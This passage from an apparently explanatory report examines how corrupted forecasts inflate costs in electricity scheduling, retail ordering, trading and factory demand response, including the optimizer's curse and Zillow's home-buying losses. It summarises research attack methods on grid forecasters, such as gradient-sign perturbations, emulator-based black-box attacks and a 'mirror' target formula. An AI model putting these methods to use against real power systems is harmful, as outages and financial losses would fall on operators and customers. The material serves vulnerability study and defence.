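| 98 | 100 | Exact match | €0 |
| 97 | 99 | 1 MWh short | €1,000 |
| 95 | 97 | 3 MWh short | €3,000 |

A forecast 5% above the uncorrupted forecast of 100 MWh adds €100 to the cost, while one 5% below it adds €2,960. Measures such as the average absolute error give both forecasts the same score.

The buffer absorbs the first 2 MWh of a downward error, and on this day the error saves €40. Each further MWh costs €1,000. The cost therefore changes with almost every change in the forecast, whereas regret from price errors stayed constant until the plan jumped. This makes an attack easier to design, because an attacker can use the gradient of the cost to determine which way to push the forecast.

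### The newsvendor rule

The size of the buffer should depend on the two penalties, the cost of being one unit short (c_u) and the cost of having one unit too many (c_o). The standard way to calculate the buffer is the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. For a shop, *Deep Generative Demand Learning for Newsvendor and Pricing* (2024) defines c_u as the selling price minus the purchase price, and c_o as the purchase price minus whatever the shop recovers on an unsold item.

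Let F(x) be the probability that demand is at most x. Ordering one more unit saves c_u if demand exceeds x, and wastes c_o if it does not. The best order is where these balance on average:

c_o · F(x) = c_u · (1 − F(x)), so F(x) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

With penalties of €1,000 and €20, this is 1,000 / 1,020, or 98%, so the operator should schedule enough to cover demand 98% of the time. If the forecast's ordinary errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 MWh, the best buffer is 2.06 MWh, close to the 2 MWh in the example.

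A corruption that lowers the forecast uses up part of this buffer, leaving less to cover ordinary errors. The next table shows the cost averaged over those errors.

| Shift in the forecast, MWh | Buffer left, MWh | Chance of a shortage | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 4 | Under 0.01% | €80 |
| +1 | 3 | 0.1% | €60 |
| None | 2 | 2% | €49 |
| −1 | 1 | 16% | €105 |
| −2 | 0 | 50% | €407 |
| −3 | −1 | 84% | €1,085 |

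A downward shift of 2 MWh would have saved money on the day above, but it raises the average cost more than eightfold. Very small shifts add little cost, because near the best buffer the expected savings and costs of one more unit almost cancel. A downward shift of 0.1 MWh from the best buffer of 2.06 MWh adds only about €0.25.

Bad data can also shrink the buffer without changing the central forecast. Operators often set the buffer from the model's past errors, but errors on the training data can understate errors on new data (*Data-Driven Robust Inventory Planning and Advertising under Product Return*, 2026). If the records suggest a standard deviation of 0.7 MWh when the true value is 1 MWh, the rule gives a buffer of 1.44 MWh. The chance of a shortage then rises from 2% to about 7%, and the average cost from €49 to €63.

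By the same reasoning, a wind or solar operator should promise less than the expected output. Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, simulated electricity scheduling on two European grids with a penalty of 80 per unit of shortage and 5 per unit of surplus. Based on those penalties alone, the best promise is the amount that output falls below about 6% of the time, which is 5 / (80 + 5). Savings on other fuel would justify promising somewhat more.

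In one part of the study, the schedule uses the model's mean forecast minus one predicted standard deviation. A corrupted input could therefore cause a shortage by making the predicted standard deviation too small, even if the mean forecast stayed the same.

Most of the statistical detail in Manoharan's forecasts had little effect on cost. Improving the score of the forecast distribution by 12% changed the cost by less than 0.1%, although this result comes from a single training run. He also shuffled the forecast errors so that they no longer tended to occur in several regions at once, without changing the distribution within each region. This raised costs by at most 0.64%, even when he made the errors eight times larger. These results concern uncorrupted forecasts, and the main simulations treat each hour separately, without start-up decisions or limits on how fast generators can change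 output.

### Sales records that hide demand

Training data from shops often understates demand on the busiest days, even when nobody has tampered with it. When an item sells out, the sales record shows only how many the shop had in stock and leaves out the customers who left without one.

Suppose a shop has always stocked 100 items, and demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120. Its records show sales of 80, 100 and 100, because it can't sell more than it stocks. Each item costs €6 and sells for €10, and the shop can return unsold items for €5 each. Being one item short costs €4 and having one too many costs €1, so the shop should stock enough to cover demand at least 80% of the time. That means ordering 120, but the sales records make it look as if 100 has always been enough.

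Ordering 120 costs an average of €20 a day in returns. Ordering 100 costs an average of €33.33 a day in returns and missed sales, so the fault costs the shop €13.33 a day. The fault also persists, because a shop that stocks 100 can never record sales above 100. If the two penalties were equal, the best order would be 100 anyway, so the fault would cost nothing.

*What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) analyses ordering decisions based on such incomplete records, judging each ordering rule by its worst-case regret. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) examines when the hidden demand would change the order. It takes two-day demand records from a retail data set, artificially hides some of the demand, and tries 27 combinations of ordering, holding and shortage costs. One set of tests compared a cautious method that allowed for uncertainty about the hidden demand with a simpler one that used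 the estimates directly. Both methods led to the same decisions in every run for 18 of the 27 combinations.

Caution sometimes made the result worse. With an ordering cost of 0.1, a holding cost of 0.6 and a shortage cost of 1, the shop had one unit left and could restock to two. If p is the probability that it will need the second unit, restocking pays only when

p · 1 > 0.1 + 0.6 · (1 − p), or p > 0.4375

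The true probability was at most 0.3875, but the cautious method restocked in all 30 runs. A bigger buffer is therefore a poor remedy for missing data when unsold stock is expensive. These tests use partly artificial data and do not estimate what a real retailer would save.

Deliberately false records could have similar effects. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, lists retail sales and airline demand among the forecasts exposed to such attacks.

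### Start-up costs and minimum running times

Power stations add another source of loss because an operator must decide in advance which ones to switch on, a choice called unit commitment. Starting a station costs money, and once running, it may have to stay on for several hours and produce at least a minimum amount.

Suppose a running plant can supply up to 110 MW at €40 per MWh. A second plant costs €3,000 to start and €70 per MWh to run, and it must run for at least four hours at 20 MW or more. The operator wants enough capacity to cover the forecast plus 2 MW, and true demand is 105 MW for four hours.

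A forecast of 108 MW requires 110 MW of capacity, so the first plant is enough and the error costs nothing. If the forecast is 109 MW, the operator has to start the second plant. That costs €3,000 plus 4 × 20 × (70 − 40) = €2,400 in extra fuel, or €5,400 in total. A forecast of 125 MW would cost the same, because the second plant is already running at its minimum.

Now suppose true demand is 115 MW, but a corruption lowers the forecast from 115 MW to 108 MW. The operator leaves the second plant off, which saves €6,200 in start-up and fuel costs. Demand then exceeds supply by 5 MW for four hours. At €1,000 per MWh, the shortage costs €20,000, so the extra loss is €13,800.

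Wrongly shutting down a plant can also have lasting effects, since many plants must stay off for several hours before restarting. If a corrupted forecast leads the operator to shut down a plant at noon and it must stay off for six hours, it is unavailable for any peak before 18:00, even if the operator finds the error in the forecast at 13:00.

A generator's minimum output can cause a jump in cost even when the total demand figure is correct. *Modeling Load Redistribution Attacks in Integrated Electricity-Gas Systems* (2023) gives an example with two places that use 3.5 MW and 6.5 MW, joined by a 2 MW line. The generator at the first place must produce at least 5 MW when running. An attacker makes the loads look like 2.5 MW and 7.5 MW. The first generator now appears able to deliver only 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 MW, which is below its minimum, so the operator has to shut it down. The other generator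 can produce at most 5 MW, half of what the customers need. The resulting cost is $2,110, which is higher than under the worst attack that left a workable schedule.

### An early test on Swiss electricity demand

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and Zhang altered the temperature forecasts that a neural network used to predict Swiss electricity demand. The demand forecast determined which of seven simulated generators the operator switched on for the next day. When those generators could not meet the actual demand, the simulation cut off some customers (load shedding).

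The attacker did not know the model's parameters. In one version, the attacker trained a substitute model on historical data and used its gradient to choose the temperature changes. The substitute was trained on the same data as the real model, which probably helped. In the other version, the attacker estimated the real model's gradient by submitting inputs to it. With temperature changes of up to 4°F (2.2°C), the average forecast error rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%, depending on the model and method.

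Chen, Tan and Zhang tested raising and lowering the demand forecast separately. Over three weeks, they used the substitute model to raise it. Small temperature changes mostly added start-up costs. Larger ones sometimes produced a completely different generator schedule, and on some days the added cost was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. That is about $290,000 to $360,000, or 17% to 21% of a normal day's cost.

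They then lowered the forecast on 70 days, with changes of up to 4°F.

| How the attacker chose the changes | Days with load shedding | Days with ramp violations |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | 27% | 90% |
| Queries to the real model | 31% | 86% |

A ramp violation means demand changed faster than the running generators could follow. The study gives no comparable figures for uncorrupted forecasts, so the table does not show how many of these failures the attack caused. This makes the ramp figures especially hard to interpret. The study also counts the days with load shedding but does not price the lost supply, so the harm is difficult to compare with the cost increases from the other attack.

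The size of the reserve helps explain the shortages. The operator kept spare generating capacity equal to 3% of forecast demand, or 240 MW for a forecast of 8,000 MW. This was about twice the average forecast error without an attack, but the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. In one example, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and actual demand at midday exceeded the available capacity. The simulation ignored limits on power lines, and including them could have made the results worse.

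### Demand, renewable and inertia forecasts in other grid studies

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility* used a similar attack with Texas data from 2012, but gave the attacker white-box access. Allowing changes of up to 5% raised a quarter's generation costs by 17%. When more than 40% of energy came from renewables, the increase was 23%. One likely reason is that fuel-burning plants then cover a smaller remainder, so the same error is a larger share of their output. If demand is 100 MWh and renewables supply 40 MWh, a 5 MWh error is 5% of demand but more than 8% of the 60 MWh the other plants must produce.

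The most vulnerable hours were mainly between 11:00 and 19:00, when demand was high. The model stores or wastes surplus electricity and covers shortfalls with more expensive plants. It leaves out start-up costs and load shedding, so its cost increases come from a different source than the Swiss ones.

The study gives the cost of the 17% increase as about $20 million in one place and $200 million in another. The larger figure is more plausible, because if average demand was half the 80,000 MW peak, the smaller one would imply a total generation cost of only about $1.35 per MWh.

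Attacks on renewable forecasts can affect the schedule in the same way. *On Vulnerability of Renewable Energy Forecasting* (2023) reports that altering online weather data for a simulated grid with 30 connection points caused severe economic losses and could cause the power system to collapse. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes a similar attack designed to maximise economic cost and carbon emissions.

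Some attacks aim to cause high costs with a small change in the forecast. *Vulnerability and Impact of Machine Learning-Based Inertia Forecasting* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents one against forecasts of inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to slow changes in a grid's frequency after a fault. When the forecast is just above the required level, a small reduction can make the operator run extra plants. In a simulation of the British system, the attack raised operating costs while keeping the corrupted forecast close to the original.

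### Spare capacity and the timing of an error

*Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studies a grid restarting after a blackout. An operator divides the grid into four small networks and reconnects customers in stages, based on forecasts of their power use. Most generators run at a fixed output during each stage, so a few flexible ones must absorb any forecast error.

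The researchers altered weather inputs to corrupt the demand forecasts at seven points. In one network, changing four input values was enough to make the second stage fail, leaving 81% of demand without power. Another network completed every stage under attack. The operator reconnected equipment in the same order with uncorrupted and corrupted forecasts, so comparing the two sequences would not have revealed the problem. The plan failed because its generators could not supply the true demand.

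In a test with eight altered values, the vulnerable network handled a 21 kW error during the first stage. It failed in the second, when the forecast load was 2,822 kW and the actual load was 2,844 kW, an error of 22 kW or 0.8%. During the first stage, the flexible generators could run at any output up to their maximum. From the second stage onwards, a limit on how quickly they could change output left them too little room to cover the error.

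## Why the optimiser picks the options whose forecasts are too good

A model's forecasts can be right on average for every option and still be too high, on average, for the option the optimiser picks. The optimiser picks whichever option looks best, and an option is more likely to look best when its forecast is too high. This problem is separate from the extreme portfolio weights described earlier, which arise because an optimiser responds strongly to small errors. It can cause losses even when the operator is only choosing one of several fixed trades.

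### Ten trades that all lose money

Suppose a battery operator has ten possible trades each day, each of which would lose €1 after costs. The forecast for each trade has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €1. The operator makes the trade with the highest forecast profit, or stays idle if no trade is forecast to be profitable.

The largest of ten such errors averages €1.54, so the trade with the highest forecast appears to earn about €0.54 on average. A single trade looks profitable only if its error exceeds €1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that none of the ten looks profitable is 0.841¹⁰, or 18%, so the operator trades on 82% of days. The trades it makes have an average forecast profit of €0.71, but each loses €1. The operator therefore loses an average of €0.82 a day, compared with nothing if it stayed idle.

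A check of all ten forecasts would find an average error of zero. The bias appears only in the forecasts the operator acts on, and it grows with the number of options:

| Possible trades | Average value the best one seems to have | Days on which some trade looks profitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −€1.00 | 16% |
| 3 | −€0.15 | 40% |
| 10 | +€0.54 | 82% |
| 100 | +€1.51 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | +€2.24 | Over 99.9% |

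The bias is also proportional to the standard deviation of the forecast errors. If that falls to €0.50, the highest forecast among the ten trades averages −€0.23, and the operator trades on only 21% of days.

If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten trades, the bias from picking the highest forecast falls from €1.54 to €1.09, because shared errors do not change how the trades rank. A shared error can still make the best trade look better than staying idle.

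### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i and Vᵢ its estimate, which is right on average. Call the option with the highest estimate s, and the option that is truly best b. Option s has the highest estimate, so Vₛ is always at least V_b. Taking averages gives

E[Vₛ] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μₛ]

The last step holds because no option is truly worth more than b. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. Smith and Winkler call the average gap the expected disappointment. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, normally distributed or equal in size.

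The bias also affects plans that an optimiser picks from a continuous range. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that if a decision minimises average cost on past data, its cost on that data is, on average, no higher than its true expected cost. The paper relates this to overfitting in machine learning.

Disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, because errors then change the choice less often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are equally spaced, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The paper's original figures were too low for every case except equal values, so these come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007):

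| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is different from regret. In the first row, all three options are equally good, so the choice causes no regret even though the result is 0.85 worse than expected. In the ten-trade example, the operator loses money because the inflated forecast makes trading look better than staying idle, which is actually the better choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct the results of randomised experiments, treats regret as a separate objective from two versions of the selection bias and finds that the best correction depends on the objective.

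### Corrupting one option

The optimiser's choice also determines which corrupted forecasts cost money. Suppose one trade is worth €3, nine others are worth −€1 each, and the uncorrupted forecasts are exactly right. The operator can make at most one trade.

| Corruption | Average error over the ten forecasts | Choice | Profit | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | Good trade | €3 | €0 |
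| One bad trade lowered by €5 | €0.50 | Good trade | €3 | €0 |
| All nine bad trades lowered by €5 | €4.50 | Good trade | €3 | €0 |
| Good trade raised by €5 | €0.50 | Good trade | €3 | €0 |
| Good trade lowered by €5 | €0.50 | Idle | €0 | €3 |
| One bad trade raised by €5 | €0.50 | Bad trade | −€1 | €4 |

Overstating the forecast for one rejected trade by €5 is enough to make the optimiser choose it, which loses €4. Understating it by €5 loses nothing, because the trade is rejected anyway. The average error across the ten trades is €0.50 in both cases. With 100 trades, the average error would be €0.05, but the loss would still be €4. The average error over all the options can therefore badly understate the damage from a corrupted forecast.

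Rare faults also affect the optimiser's choice more often when it has more options. Suppose each option independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that makes it look like the best trade. At least one such fault then occurs on about 1% of days with ten options and about 63% of days with 1,000.

In the table, the attacker has to raise the bad trade's forecast by more than €4 to cause a €4 loss. Ordinary forecast errors can account for most of that increase. If random error has already raised the bad trade's forecast to €2.90, adding €0.20 puts it ahead of the good trade and causes the same loss.

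If the operator compares forecasts with results only for the trades it made, a gap between forecast and realised profit is not enough to show that the data are faulty. In the earlier ten-trade example, the forecasts for the chosen trades were too high by €1.71 on average without any corruption.

### How the winner's curse differs

The better-known winner's curse happens in auctions, where the selection comes from competition between bidders. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 paper on this kind of bidding, *Competitive bidding in high-risk situations* by Capen, Clapp and Campbell.

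Suppose ten companies bid for an oil field that is worth €100 million to any of them. Each company makes one unbiased estimate of the field's value and bids that amount. The errors in the estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of €10 million. The highest bid averages €115 million, so the winner loses about €15 million on average.

The optimizer's curse can occur without competitors, because a single operator compares its own forecasts. To correct for it, the battery operator has to allow for the number of trades it considered, rather than the number of rivals as a bidder would.

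The terms overlap in practice. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use "winner's curse" for a bias in product tests at Meta. The company launches the changes that did best in its tests, and those same tests overstate how much the changes help.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes it bought using price forecasts. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. The company had to forecast each home's price three to six months ahead and aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

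Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow Group's *Form 8-K* (2021) reported a $304.4 million write-down for that quarter, because the company had paid more for homes than it now expected to recover after selling costs. The board decided on 2 November to close the business, citing unpredictable home prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, none of which involved tampering.

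Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* reported full-year write-downs of $407.9 million and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million in the division that included Zillow Offers. The pre-tax loss also includes staff, interest and restructuring costs, so it overstates the loss from bad forecasts. The write-downs depended partly on new price forecasts, and Zillow Group later said its fourth-quarter inventory losses were lower than expected.

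These filings show that Zillow overpaid, but not whether selection was the reason. Selection was possible because, as Zillow Group (2021) said on its earnings call, only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted one. An owner is more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the homes Zillow bought may have been ones it had overvalued. In that case, the sellers would have done the selecting, using what they knew about their own homes. This has the same effect on the buyer as the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse, though it is not the usual form of either.

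Zillow's published home-value estimates had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. If errors in its offers were normally distributed with the smaller median error, their standard deviation would be 3.9%. If the correlation between overpricing and a seller's willingness to accept was only 0.3, the accepted offers would be about 2.1% too high on average, which is as large as the margin Zillow was aiming for. This estimate is rough because the correlation is assumed and the actual offers also used input from pricing analysts.

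Zillow's explanation points to an error that affected all homes at once. On the earnings call, its finance chief said that the forecasts had lagged when price growth accelerated in the first half of 2021, and that growth then slowed sharply in the second half. The return per home, before interest, fell from about 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Selection makes the purchased homes look too valuable in every quarter, so a constant selection effect cannot explain a swing from unexpectedly high profits to losses.

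The two explanations can work together. When forecasts are too high for every home, every offer rises and more sellers accept, so the company buys the most homes when it is most overoptimistic. Zillow's surge in purchases in the third quarter fits this pattern, but Zillow had also decided to buy homes faster.

Investors suing Zillow allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to catch up with competitors, according to a court order reprinted in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026). If this is true, some of the overpayment was deliberate and came from neither selection nor the forecasts. Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the changes as manual adjustments meant to make the pricing algorithms more accurate. The lower courts have allowed the case to proceed as a class action but have not ruled on whether the allegation is true. Zillow has asked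 the Supreme Court to review that decision (Real Estate News, 2026).

Individual sales do not establish why Zillow overpaid either. Fortune (2022) traced a house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow bought it for $350,000 and sold it about three months later for $329,000, a loss of $21,000 before other costs. Zillow clearly overpaid, but a general forecasting error, selection or a manual increase could each have produced the purchase price.

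A better test would compare homes whose owners accepted Zillow's offer with homes whose owners refused and sold to someone else in the same month. If Zillow had overvalued the first group more, that would be evidence of selection. The median errors in the annual report cannot be used for this test because they cover homes in general, not the ones Zillow bought.

### Shrinking forecasts towards a prior

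Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". This is a form of the shrinkage described earlier for portfolios, with each forecast moving towards a prior, meaning a belief about how much options of this kind are usually worth. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, and the forecast errors have standard deviation σ, the adjusted value of a forecast V is

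m + (V − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Bayesian adjustment moves noisier forecasts further towards the prior. If the prior and the errors are described correctly, the adjusted values are right on average even for the chosen option, so the expected disappointment is zero.

Suppose the battery operator has records of 100 past trades, whose profits averaged −€1 with a standard deviation of €1. If forecast errors also have a standard deviation of €1, the operator corrects each forecast by moving it halfway towards −€1. The typical best forecast of +€0.54 becomes −€0.23, so the operator does not trade. It now trades only when the original forecast is above €1. If all ten of today's trades are truly worth −€1, as before, the operator trades on 21% of days instead of 82%. But it would also reject a trade that is truly worth €0.80 and has an accurate forecast.

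When forecasts differ in quality, shrinkage can change their ranking. With the same prior, a forecast of €3 with an error of €2 shrinks to −€0.20, while a forecast of €2 with an error of €0.50 shrinks to €1.40. If the forecasts are equally noisy, they keep their order. Shrinkage then makes it harder for an attacker to get a bad trade chosen over staying idle, but no harder to get it chosen over a better trade.

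The method also depends on the prior being right. In an earlier version of *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably especially when the analyst reports only selected results. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, and in the 2026 version they report that it has less bias than existing methods even when some of its assumptions are badly wrong.

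An attacker who can change the historical records can weaken this protection, and an accidental error such as a misplaced decimal point could do the same. If one of the battery operator's 100 records is €30 too high, the average past profit rises only from −€1 to −€0.70, but the standard deviation rises from €1 to about €3.15. Past trades now seem to vary so much that a high forecast looks believable, so each forecast moves only about 9% of the way towards the prior. A trade needs a forecast of just €0.07 to look profitable, and the operator trades on 78% of days, almost as often as with no shrinkage.

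The operator is better protected if the prior comes from records the attacker cannot reach. Some methods estimate it from the current options instead. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar article published a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which data on a group of options can help set the prior for each one. A corrupted forecast can then influence the prior that is supposed to correct it.

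## Losses measured in complete systems

The effects described so far can reinforce or offset one another within a single pipeline, so researchers have to run the forecaster and the optimiser together and value the resulting plan at the true prices to measure the loss from a corrupted input. A few studies of batteries, factories and share trading have done this, and the losses they found range from a few percent of the savings to more than the whole profit.

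### A battery attacked through an emulator

*Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* (Cramer, 2024) simulates a large battery that buys and sells electricity a day ahead. One model predicts the 24 hourly prices from forecasts of residual load, which is electricity demand minus wind and solar output. A linear programme then chooses the trades. The attacker can alter the residual load forecasts but cannot see the price model or the optimiser.

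To choose the changes, the attacker trains an emulator, a single model g that predicts the battery's trades directly from the residual load forecasts. The emulator imitates the forecaster and the optimiser together, whereas the Swiss attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* used a substitute for the forecaster alone. The battery's real plan changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attacker. An emulator fitted to many days of trades changes smoothly, so its gradient shows which input changes usually go with different trades.

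The attack pushes the trades towards their historical average, x̄, because a battery that operates at a constant rate cannot profit from price differences. It takes a single gradient-sign step:

z̃ = z − ε · sign(∇‖g(z) − x̄‖²)

The attacker needs records of the battery's past trades as well as its inputs. Cramer considers this realistic for someone who can monitor the data going into and out of the company. But a trading firm would normally keep its commitments confidential, so this attack requires more than public data.

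On 1 July 2019, the battery with uncorrupted inputs charged between midnight and 4 am, sold between 5 and 7 am when prices peaked, and began recharging around noon. Attacks on the inputs made it start recharging earlier, and at one attack rate it was buying between 6 and 7 am, when morning prices were highest.

Cramer repeated the simulation for every day of 2019, with attack rates from 0 to 1 and three price models. Two were neural networks, and the third used LASSO regression, a linear method that penalises large weights during training. Without an attack, the networks earned significantly more than the LASSO model. As the attack rate rose, their profits fell quickly and turned into losses, while the LASSO model's profits fell much more slowly.

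The penalty had shrunk the LASSO model's weights so much that its constant term dominated the forecast. Most entries in its Jacobian were therefore small, so changing the inputs had little effect. A constant forecast can still earn a battery some money because it contains a separate price for each hour, which captures the usual daily pattern. But it is the same on windy and calm days, which probably explains the lower profit.

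The networks' losses are larger than they would have been if the attack had reached its target. A battery that trades the same amount in every hour earns roughly nothing, so reaching the target would have removed the profit without causing a large loss. The battery lost money because it kept trading, but in the wrong hours, as the two-hour battery did when its plan reversed.

The paper gives the battery's capacity as 1,200 kWh, which is probably a slip for 1,200 MWh. Its profit chart shows averages and variances of daily results on a scale from −€40,000 to €30,000. To make €10,000 in a day, a 1,200 kWh battery would have to earn over €8,000 per MWh of capacity, compared with about €8 for a 1,200 MWh battery. The battery's schedule chart also shows stored energy in the hundreds, apparently of MWh. The correction does not affect the ratio of loss to profit, because a linear programme's trades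 scale with the size of the battery.

The journal paper *A black-box adversarial attack on demand side management* (Cramer and Gao, 2024) covers factories as well as batteries. According to Kortmann and Cramer, it found that attacks can cause significant economic losses even when the attacker knows neither the price model nor the scheduling model.

### Mirroring the price forecast

Kortmann and Cramer reach a more reassuring conclusion from their own experiment, which uses the German factories described in the first section. They trained a convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its inputs, on prices from 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for testing. The attacker has white-box access to this network.

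The study compared two attacks. The untargeted one pushes the forecast as far as possible from its uncorrupted value. At the start, this distance and the gradient of the squared error are both zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. The study therefore added a little random noise to the reference forecast.

The other attack, called the mirror attack, tries to make expensive hours look cheap and cheap hours look expensive. If μ is the day's average forecast price, the target profile is

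c′ = μ − 3(ĉ − μ)

For the two-hour battery, with forecasts of €50 and €54, μ is €52 and the target forecasts are €58 and €46. The battery goes idle once the attack has moved the forecast 19% of the way to the target, and it trades in the wrong direction after 31%.

Both attacks take ten gradient-sign steps of 0.133ε, so an input that moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit of ε on the eighth step. Kortmann and Cramer then remove physically impossible changes, such as solar output at night or negative wind power. The untargeted attack often pushed solar output below zero, so this filter sometimes removed much of the attack's effect.

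The untargeted attack moved the price forecasts two to three times as far as the mirror attack, measured by either average squared or average absolute change, but it cost the factories much less. At ε = 0.5, they kept more than 70% of their savings under the untargeted attack and almost none under the mirror attack. Up to ε = 0.1, the untargeted attack barely changed their electricity bills.

On 29 November 2024, for example, an untargeted attack with ε = 1 lowered the whole price forecast, which does little harm to a factory with a fixed daily output. The mirror attack left the average forecast price about the same but roughly reversed the ranking of the hours by price.

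Ranking attacks by forecast error would therefore put them in the wrong order for a factory owner. The earlier battery studies found a similar mismatch without any attack, as did *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026). There, general-purpose forecasters called TabPFN models had the lowest forecast errors in Germany, Poland and Spain, but lower errors did not always mean higher battery profits.

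### How much of the plan changed

Kortmann and Cramer also measured how far the attacks changed the solution of the linear programme. At a corner, some variables are at their limits and the constraints determine the rest, which are called the *basis*. When the solution moves to a neighbouring corner, one variable leaves the basis and another enters, so the share of exchanged variables roughly indicates how far the plan has moved.

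These exchanges were counted after the solver had removed redundant parts of the problem, leaving 18 variables and 41 constraints. With ε = 0.5, about 45% of the basis changed for a plant with 50% spare capacity, compared with 5% for a plant with 5% spare capacity. The mirror attack changed more of the basis than the untargeted attack, as its higher cost would suggest.

The share of exchanged variables is useful for checking whether an attack affects the plan at all, but it does not measure the money lost. Moving a purchase between two hours with nearly equal prices changes the basis but costs very little. The basis can even change while the plan stays the same, if more constraints meet at a corner than are needed to define it.

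One of the factories could also shut down completely, which requires yes-or-no decisions. At ε = 0.5, the mirror attack changed over 10% of these decisions and the untargeted attack about 7%. Some days had several changes and others had none. Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that including yes-or-no decisions made the factory more vulnerable.

### Spare capacity and the seasons

To measure the effect of flexibility, Kortmann and Cramer simulated a 1 MW plant with three hours of product storage and varied its spare capacity from 5% to 50%.

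Plants with more spare capacity saved more without an attack and lost more euros under one. These effects nearly balanced up to about ε = 0.25, so all versions of the plant lost a similar share of their savings. Above ε = 0.35, the mirror attack reversed the usual ranking, and plants with more spare capacity had higher bills. At ε = 0.5, the plant with 50% spare capacity paid as much as it would have at constant load.

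The season mattered more than spare capacity. For each month of 2024, the researchers retrained the price model without that month's data and tested the most flexible plant. The plant saved the most in the summer months and kept some of those savings under a mirror attack with ε = 0.5. It saved less in the winter months, when the same attack removed nearly all its savings.

They attribute this to solar power, which gives summer prices a strong daily shape that is hard for the attack to reverse. In the geometry described earlier, a deep midday dip in prices puts the forecast far from the boundary where the plan changes. Most of the study's results come from November, so they probably overstate the share of savings that the mirror attack would destroy over a whole year.

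### Four electrolysis plants

The researchers also simulated four kinds of plant that use electricity to drive chemical reactions. These produce copper, aluminium, chlorine (the chlor-alkali plant) and hydrogen from water (the PEM plant). The table shows their electricity costs for November 2024 under the mirror attack. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded euro amounts.

| Plant | Bill at constant load | Savings without attack | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.5 | Savings left at ε = 0.1 | Savings left at ε = 0.5 |
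|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €1,233,000 | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 | 96% | 25% |
| Chlor-alkali | €193,000 | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 | 93% | 11% |
| Aluminium | €7,412,000 | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 | 94% | −32% |
| PEM hydrogen | €8,235,000 | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 | 95% | 12% |

At ε = 0.5, the aluminium plant would have paid €96,500 less if it had ignored the forecasts and run at constant load. Its savings turned into a loss once ε passed 0.375. The other three plants still saved money at ε = 0.5, though the chlor-alkali plant saved only a little.

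Losses grow much faster than the attack rate, ε. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied losses by 13 to 24. The earlier result on average regret suggests that losses grow with the square of ε, which would give a factor of 25. Because losses grow this fast, the same plants can lose about 5% of their savings at one attack rate and nearly all of those savings at another.

### How large is a stealthy loss?

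Kortmann and Cramer conclude that demand response keeps more than 90% of its financial advantage under attacks that a person would be unlikely to notice. Cramer's battery paper, however, warns that small changes in the inputs can cause significant financial damage. Eike Cramer worked on both papers, but their experiments differ in several ways.

| | Battery | Factories |
|---|---|---|
| Result with the system switched off | Zero profit | Bill at constant load |
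| What the attack tries to change | The trades, through an emulator | The price forecast |
| What the attacker knows | Past inputs and trades | The whole price model |
| Attack rates tested | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Limit of stealth | None given | ε = 0.1 |
| Test period | 2019 | 2024, mostly November |

The different baselines explain little of the difference between the results, because both mark the point at which the system stops being worth using. In both experiments, a large enough attack could push the system past that point, so that the battery lost money or the aluminium plant would have done better at constant load.

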